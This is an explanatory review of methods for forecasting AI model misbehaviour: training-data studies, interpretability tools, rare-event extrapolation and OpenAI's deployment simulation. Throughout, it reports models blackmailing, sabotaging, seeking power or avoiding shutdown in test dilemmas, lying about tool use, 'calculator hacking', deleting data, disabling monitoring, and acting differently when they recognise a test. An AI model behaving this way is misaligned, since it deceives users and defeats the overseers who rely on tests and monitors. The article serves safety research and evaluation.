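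Warnings during training may be more practical. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, misaligned answers appeared once the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5% bad data, when the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. However, the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already found it in misaligned models.

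### Good behaviour that carries over

Developers also rely on this kind of spread, because they can't train a model on every situation in which it might do harm. They have to hope that good behaviour on the training examples carries over to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens. Their test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it can pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They worked mainly with older Claude models, which Anthropic had pretrained before the test was public.

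Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the answers so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant made the same decisions in both sets of examples, so the explanations seem to have caused the larger drop.

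Less direct examples worked even better. In a set of "difficult advice" conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. These conversations were much less like the test, but training on them cut misbehaviour to about 1%, with about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of direct examples. In the last stage of preparing the data, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

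The two approaches differed most on other tests. Training directly on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the score on the test dilemmas but not on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour, while training on the advice data improved both. Kutasov and colleagues consider the direct approach risky because it can remove the behaviour that reveals a problem without fixing the problem. Anthropic had used the direct approach for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never committed blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

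Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, even though few of them resembled the test. It reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and in others the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. This fits the persona explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, as though it were continuing a story about a different AI. Pretraining text contains many stories about machines that turn against people.

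Kutasov and colleagues found several of these encouraging results surprising and can't fully explain why the methods work. They discovered what carried over by testing many datasets. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages it.

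## What reading a model's internals lets developers predict

Researchers can follow parts of a language model's computation well enough to explain some of its answers and deliberately change others. They have much less evidence that this helps them predict answers the model hasn't given yet. One of the more accurate forecasting methods trains a second network on the model's internal activity, and nobody can interpret that second network either.

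### Why a list of weights explains so little

While a model answers a question, developers can record each neuron's activity as one number per token. But many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common, so developers cannot label every neuron with a single concept and read the computation from the labels. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons that respond to both poetry and dice.

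The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. In a three-neuron example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A model with 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts if each used one neuron, but 499,500 (1,000 × 999 / 2) if each used a pair.

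The drawback is that concepts can interfere with one another. If neurons could only be on or off, a cat on a chair would switch on all three, and so would a cat with some bread. Real neurons have degrees of activity, which helps, but a model can keep this many concepts apart only if few of them come up at once. Superposition would also spread every concept over several neurons and give every neuron a part in several concepts, so looking at neurons one at a time wouldn't reveal much.

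In an early attempt to label neurons, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of what activated each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

Cammarata, who worked on that project at OpenAI, now thinks researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. His description is better than "cats and cars" because it applies to pictures the model hasn't yet been shown. He thinks other neurons came to detect related things during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

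Using modern AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and put the figure at roughly 90%. Another 7% had two related functions, and he could not yet explain 2% to 4%.

As Zvi points out, these figures don't mean that researchers have gone from understanding 1.7% of neurons to understanding 90%. The figures come from different models and use different standards. A neuron can have one main function even if a short description of that function fails to account for half of its activity. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed.

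### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers who accept superposition need a way to separate the mixed concepts. From 2023 their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on recordings of a larger model's activity.

The input, x, is the list of neuron activities at one place in the model for one token, perhaps 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild the original from f:

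f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the autoencoder's own weights, and x̂ is its copy of x. Over millions of recordings, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the copy. The second penalizes every nonzero entry in f, so the autoencoder learns to describe each recording with only a few entries. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero entries but makes the copy less accurate. Some versions drop the penalty and limit f to a fixed number of nonzero entries.

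Each entry in f is a feature with a direction, which is the pattern of neuron activity it adds to the copy, and a strength, which is its value for the current token. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 often fire together, as they do for "cat" in the three-neuron example, and the recording is (1, 1, 0). The autoencoder could represent it with one feature for each neuron, both with a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. Or it could use a single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) and a strength of 1.41. Both copies are perfect, but the single feature has a penalty of only 1.41λ, so training favours it, and the autoencoder can learn a feature for "cat" without labels.

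Once a feature has been found, a researcher or another language model labels it by looking at the passages in which it is strongest and guessing what they have in common. The guess can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. Teams that mapped the same model also produced different maps.

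### Tracing a path from prompt to answer

A list of active features doesn't show how a model gets from one concept to the next. Circuit tracing is an attempt to find these connections. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* developed it on an 18-layer model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The method has four steps.

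1. Researchers train a stand-in for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the neurons' output from their input.
2. They run a prompt through the original model and compare its activity with the stand-in's. Wherever the two differ, they add a correction, called an error node, which nobody can interpret. They copy the attention pattern, meaning which tokens the model takes information from, directly from the original.
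3. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the others and the score of the final token. They then drop the weak links and group similar features by hand. The result is called an attribution graph.
4. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

For example, Claude completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", so the model had not simply memorised the whole sentence. It also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

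Claude can select possible rhymes before it starts a line of poetry. In one couplet, the first line ends with "grab it", and Claude continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to look for a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the second line. The "rabbit" features also affected the words before the rhyme by strengthening features related to comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit".

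The researchers then strengthened the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. A poem about moonlight, whose second line had ended in "night", now ended with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the original couplet, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break. This is strong evidence that the features help determine the ending, at least in poems where researchers can find them. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The stand-in may have had no features for the other planned words, or the model may not always plan.

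### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing its features, but its explanation can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one to add 36 and 59, when it had not. Lindsey and colleagues think this happened because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to do arithmetic separately, as training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers.

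The addition features are also active in text where few people would expect addition. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model gave the year as 1998.

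An explanation a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Reasoning it writes beforehand is more useful, because it becomes part of the context for the answer. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that this reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside the model. Developers who rely on it to foresee bad behaviour could miss steps that the model never wrote down.

### What the traces leave out

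Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, so readers can't use them to estimate how often models plan ahead or reason in two steps. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention is the largest known gap. The method copies the attention pattern from the original model, so a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. In one experiment, Claude was asked for the opposite of "small" in French. A crucial link between the features for "opposite" and those for "large" seemed to run through attention, so the method couldn't trace it. The error nodes are another gap, since they contain whatever the 30 million features did not reproduce.

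The checks on the original model also have limits. To make Claude give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength. The result showed that the features can control the answer, but a developer can't assume they have the same effect at normal strength.

### Whether features beat simpler tools

The main rival to the sparse autoencoder is the linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten calls "the dumbest possible technique". To build a probe for cats, a researcher runs texts about cats through the model and averages the activity. In a model with three neurons, the average might be (0.8, 0, 0.35). For any new text with activities a₁, a₂ and a₃, the probe calculates

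score = 0.8a₁ + 0.35a₃

and a high score suggests that the text has something to do with cats. More careful versions also use texts that aren't about cats and adjust the numbers to separate the two groups.

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes at recognising requests with harmful intent. The autoencoders did worse, and had no advantage on unfamiliar kinds of request. According to Astral Codex Ten, feature maps generally failed to outperform simpler methods at useful tasks such as lie detection. One likely reason is that a probe can use all of the model's original activity, while a detector built on an autoencoder's features loses whatever the autoencoder failed to copy.

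The best reply is that probes and sparse autoencoders do different jobs. Researchers can't build a probe without examples of what they want to detect, while a sparse autoencoder may reveal something nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" this way. Anthropic has also kept using sparse autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 calls them valuable and presents a version that averages a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation.

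According to a summary by Africa (2026) in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata found that sparse autoencoders mostly produced copies of existing neurons. If that holds for other models, researchers could skip training an autoencoder. A commenter on the summary noted that they could then trace circuits through the original network instead of a substitute for it.

DeepMind's result is a good reason to try a probe first whenever labelled examples are available. It provides little evidence about how to search for unknown problems, because there are no labelled examples of them to train a probe on.

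### Forecasting an answer before its first token

An attribution graph explains an answer that the model has already given. Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" and worked backwards. To predict the end of a new couplet, someone would have to read the features at the line break before the model wrote the next line, and in about half of the poems they would find no features there for a planned rhyme.

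*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) describes an attempt to make forecasts of this kind for prompts in general. A second, smaller network, called a metamodel, receives the activity of a language model that has just read a prompt and predicts the model's average activity while it writes its answer. This could be useful because reading a prompt takes far less computation than writing many sample answers to it.

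The approach builds on work earlier in 2026 by Jiralerspong and other colleagues, who predicted an answer's average activity from the activity at the last token of the prompt. They used 500,000 prompts with one answer to each, but a single answer depends partly on chance. He and Jiralerspong also used 500,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots, but had the model, Qwen3.5-9B, answer each one four times. This allowed them to forecast the spread of the answers as well as the average.

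They measured accuracy on 3,000 new prompts with

R² = 1 − Σ‖actual − forecast‖² / Σ‖actual − overall average‖²

where "actual" is the average activity over the four answers to a prompt. A forecaster who always guessed the overall average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The table shows the results for these prompts and for two collections that the metamodels had not trained on. WeirdChat is a catalogue of prompts that produce unexpected behaviour, and IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions.

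| Forecasting method | New chatbot prompts | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, last token of the prompt | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Neural network, every token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The linear formula, a strong baseline, beat the neural network when there were few training prompts. It stopped improving as more were added, while the network kept improving up to the full 500,000. On ordinary prompts, the network's remaining error was a little over half the formula's. Adding prompts helped more than adding answers to each prompt.

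Developers can forecast a model's activity with a high R² without knowing what the model will say. An answer about bird flu will produce activity typical of text about bird flu, whichever advice it gives. Another experiment suggests that the forecasts capture a lot of this kind of information. In it, He and Jiralerspong recorded the activity of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it read the prompts, and used that to forecast the activity of Qwen3.5-9B. With 100,000 training prompts, R² was 0.81, compared with 0.86 when they used Qwen3.5's own activity. For Google's Gemma 4, which comes from a different family, the figures were 0.82 and 0.85.

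So most of the accuracy probably comes from things any capable model could pick up from the prompt, such as the subject and the kind of answer it calls for. The last few hundredths of accuracy would matter more to a developer who wants to know what is peculiar to one model.

The experiment most relevant to safety tested whether the forecasts could reveal bad behaviour in advance. He and Jiralerspong trained simple detectors on the model's activity during real answers, for behaviours such as deception and unsafe responses about self-harm, then applied them to the forecasts. For comparison, other detectors predicted the behaviour directly from the model's activity on the prompt. On one standard measure, the neural network's forecasts gave better results than this direct method in all four groups of behaviours, although some of the gains were small. GPT-6 Luna labelled which answers were bad,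 and people did not check the labels extensively.

The forecasts of the spread were less reliable. The simplest version ranked ordinary prompts fairly well by how much their answers varied, but it overestimated the variance by about 50%. On WeirdChat, it predicted nearly twice the true variance. For Gemma 4, its ranking of the prompts was no better than chance. Developers need the spread to estimate how often rare behaviour will occur, because such behaviour is far from the average answer.

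He and Jiralerspong studied only one layer in each of the two models they made forecasts for, and they used at most 16 answers per prompt. A different sampling temperature would require a new metamodel. Averaging over the whole answer may also hide a harmful sentence in an otherwise ordinary reply. A developer still needs the prompt, so the method can't show which untried prompts will cause problems.

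### What interpretability teams were aiming for in late 2026

By the end of 2026, two of the leading teams had moved away from trying to understand models completely. Anthropic's team had long pursued that goal by breaking networks down into readable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) writes that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research.

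Lindsey's reasons largely concern the limits of written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers who read only a model's text will miss more of what it does. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

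Most of this work concerns behaviour that is happening or has already happened. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will shape future models, which is harder because, according to the same update, alignment training often generalises poorly.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes measuring progress by results on practical tasks. Nanda said in a talk the day after its publication, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that one influence on him was Anthropic's use of interpretability to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Cammarata, who is more ambitious, thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than finding one concept in it, such as deception.

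Anthropic has also developed the natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's activity in ordinary language. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* explains that sparse autoencoders find concepts without labelled examples, but somebody still has to interpret the features. Earlier tools that put activity into words needed examples with known meanings. The natural language autoencoder needs neither labelled examples nor a person to interpret features. One network writes a description of the activity, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone.

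Anthropic tested it on a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. An AI agent investigating the model found the cause of the misalignment more often with these descriptions than with other tools, even though it couldn't see the training data. The test is fair because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. But it measures how well the agent diagnoses an existing fault, which is easier than predicting how a healthy-looking model will behave.

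### A test for whether understanding has improved

In a more demanding test, outsiders would write new prompts and name a behaviour, such as agreeing with a false claim. One team would have access to the model's internals, and another would have only its past answers. Each team would estimate how likely the behaviour was for every prompt. The organisers would then run the model many times on each prompt to measure how often the behaviour occurred.

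The organisers could express the results as a number of trial answers. Suppose the model agrees with a false claim in 40% of its answers, and the team that can see its internals predicted 30%. The squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. Someone who ran the prompt n times and used the observed rate as a forecast would have an average squared error of

0.4 × 0.6 / n

which is 0.01 when n is 24. Reading the internals would have been worth 24 trial answers. If the other team had predicted 10%, its error would be 0.09, and its knowledge of past answers would have been worth fewer than three. For common behaviour, developers might as well run the model. Internals would be most valuable for something that happens once in 10,000 answers, because even thousands of trials may never show it.

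Adding two more baselines to the comparison would make it less likely that features come out ahead by chance. A linear probe, which takes much less compute, would show whether features add any predictive power. A forecast from a different model's activity, like the one from Qwen2.5, would show how much is predictable from the prompt alone.

Some of the forecasts should also be about changes to the model, since someone who understands a mechanism should be able to predict the effect of altering part of it. Researchers have begun to try this on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether strengthening the feature will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat such results as preliminary. A more ambitious version would forecast the side effects of a round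 of training before it began.

Winning this contest would not prove that anyone understands the model. The main neural network that He and Jiralerspong used has 134 million weights, and it can produce a good forecast without an explanation. To test understanding, the organisers would have to give a forecaster only the written explanations of the model's parts. The GPT-2 project ran this kind of test on single neurons, measuring how much of each neuron's activity its explanation accounted for.

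A forum comment, *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, refers to an equivalent measure for a whole model. Researchers would replace the model's internal activity with what the written explanations imply, test how well it still predicts text, and compare the result with models trained on less computation. The commenter thought that a model run on explanations from sparse autoencoders would only match one trained with about 0% of the original computation, even though such explanations can reveal interesting details.

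## How well tests and past conversations forecast behaviour after release

A developer who can't predict a model's answers from its internals can still test the model before release and count the failures. But even a large test uses far fewer prompts than a popular service receives, and the test prompts may not resemble the ones users send.

### What a clean test result leaves open

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that n randomly chosen test conversations contain no failures is

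(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails each independent test with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. In a billion conversations, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

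The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But the calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conversations, and developers usually pick test prompts because they are difficult or have caused trouble before. Tests also cover only the failures somebody thought of. OpenAI, for instance, had no launch test for flattery when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

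Measuring a rate takes more data than detecting a failure. The random error in a count of k cases is about √k, so the measured rate is uncertain by about 10% if a developer finds 100 cases and about 50% if they find four. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

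### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour from the test prompts that are most likely to produce it. They convert each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, p, into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. Extreme value theory implies that, for many distributions, the number of prompts falls off in a regular way among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

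log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, which gives

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

They then convert this score back into a probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose a test shows that one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Even without having seen a bad answer, the developer can extend this trend to forecast that one prompt in 10,000 has at least a 4.6% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 13% chance.

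Jones and colleagues tried the method on power-seeking. Businesses adapt a model with system prompts, and some prompts might make it more inclined to seek power. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities. It also wrote questions that offered two courses of action, one of which would increase the model's power. Other questions tested whether the model would try to avoid shutdown or to copy its weights elsewhere. The researchers could read the probability of each choice directly from the model, without sampling answers.

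The forecasts used results from 100 to 1,000 system prompts to estimate the highest probability of a bad choice among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On individual questions, they were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The gap was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than the alternative, with errors of 14 and 18 points respectively.

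The simpler method was worse at forecasting how many system prompts would lead the model to make the bad choice. Its average error was equivalent to a factor of more than 10,000, compared with about 11 for the method based on extreme values. In separate experiments on prompts asking for forbidden information, the extreme-value method's forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

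A forecast with a tenfold margin of error is imprecise, but it is more informative than a clean test result alone. The greater weakness is that each forecast uses only ten scores, so a different test sample can change it substantially. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. In addition, a model's choices on invented multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

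A harmful answer can also appear when no single prompt is especially risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Replaying real conversations

Extrapolation works only if the test prompts resemble the ones users will send. Williams and colleagues meet this condition more directly by using conversations users have already had. In their method, deployment simulation, the unreleased model writes the next reply in a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, each cut off after a user message. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has recorded before. A grader, another language model with fixed instructions, then checks each reply for known kinds, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real replies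 from the new model.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which 11 were disallowed content, such as harassment, and 9 were misaligned behaviour, such as making up web search results.

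Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made without knowing the results. For earlier models, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April. The paper relies mainly on the second set, which was registered after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

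### How the forecasts turned out

Deployment simulation was good at predicting whether the larger changes in rates of disallowed content would be rises or falls. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had previously caused trouble, got 7 right. Three of that test's six misses concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model had failed on any of its prompts, so the test could not predict any change.

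The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
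| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was impressive. The rate tripled, and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate rose to 21 times the forecast.

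Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less informative than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the broad ranking right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the GPT-5.2 figures.

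Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this simple rule, and it didn't. For each category, they scored a forecast p against the measured rate r with

loss = −[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

Lower loss is better, and a forecaster minimises expected loss by giving the true rate. The simulation did better than the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in a test for an improvement). Its loss exceeded the old rate's on fabricated facts by slightly more than it fell below it on lying about tools, and it was also higher on calculator hacking.

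The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was less accurate in 6 of the 9 that changed less, where the old rate was already a good forecast. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, so it may be fairer to judge the simulation on the categories where it forecast a large change. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from the GPT-5.2 rates by a factor of about two or more in six categories. Four of those rates moved in the predicted direction. The other two, for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, rose although the simulation had forecast a fall.

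In 6 of 9 categories, the simulation also forecast rates more accurately than the test built from difficult prompts. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the test's forecasts after seeing the results.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users start sending different messages or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying conversations users had had with GPT-5.4 through the same model. Since the users' messages were the ones GPT-5.4 had actually received, any difference from the measured rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. They compared this replay with one based on GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of the messages.

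The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation of the real service, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software, which they have since changed, generated replies differently from ChatGPT's. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so the imperfect copy of the tools may explain why the forecast for it was wrong.

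This is fairly good news for the method, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. It also means that a forecast is sometimes accurate by luck, because the two kinds of error can partly cancel out.

The audit for unknown misbehaviour has had few new behaviours to detect. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have revealed it before release if OpenAI had been running it then. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects any new behaviour with at least ten cases, which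 nobody has thoroughly tested.

OpenAI now publishes forecasts with its releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that unsafe responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When the company replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, so the simulation had apparently improved. Some of the predicted changes could still be false alarms, because the company reported a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't adjust for the number of categories tested.

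In April 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would potentially violate its harassment policy, and warned that such estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July it had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the results. The equivalent estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, was 0.0086%. Most of this apparent drop probably comes from the new way of measuring, because OpenAI expected the two models to produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall.

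### Agents that act on real systems

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and sends requests to other computers. Its next step depends on what those systems return, and they may have changed since the original conversation. Developers also can't run an untested model on live systems, since it might do the damage they are trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools by writing a plausible response to each command the agent issued. They gave this simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated record as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator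 had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Simulated records can look realistic and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so the researchers also compared simulated rates with real ones. On about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, the two were close for GPT-5.4.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring systems. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored staff use of the model. This is one of the better results for the method, because an agent's mistakes can do serious harm and the simulation forecast a change for the worse. However, some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result was only partly a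 forecast.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the card, the company added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. One reason it gave was that models can recognise when someone is testing them.

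### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, can make a test result misleading however many prompts the test contains. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test prompts as tests, it will misbehave on 0.01% of test prompts. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.95% of real conversations, which is 95 times the rate in the test.

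Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asking whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests, depending on the type of test. It also mistook 5.38% of the real conversations for tests, many of them from people who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

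Many test prompts were easy to recognise as tests because they looked like exam questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". GPT-5.2 recognised tests of mathematics and programming as easily as tests of good behaviour.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might be checking or grading it in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Automated monitors also judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

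Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 flagged 5.1% of them as tests, about the same rate as for real conversations. Replays can still contain clues, though. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. This also happens in real use, but a poor simulation of an agent's tools could make it more common.

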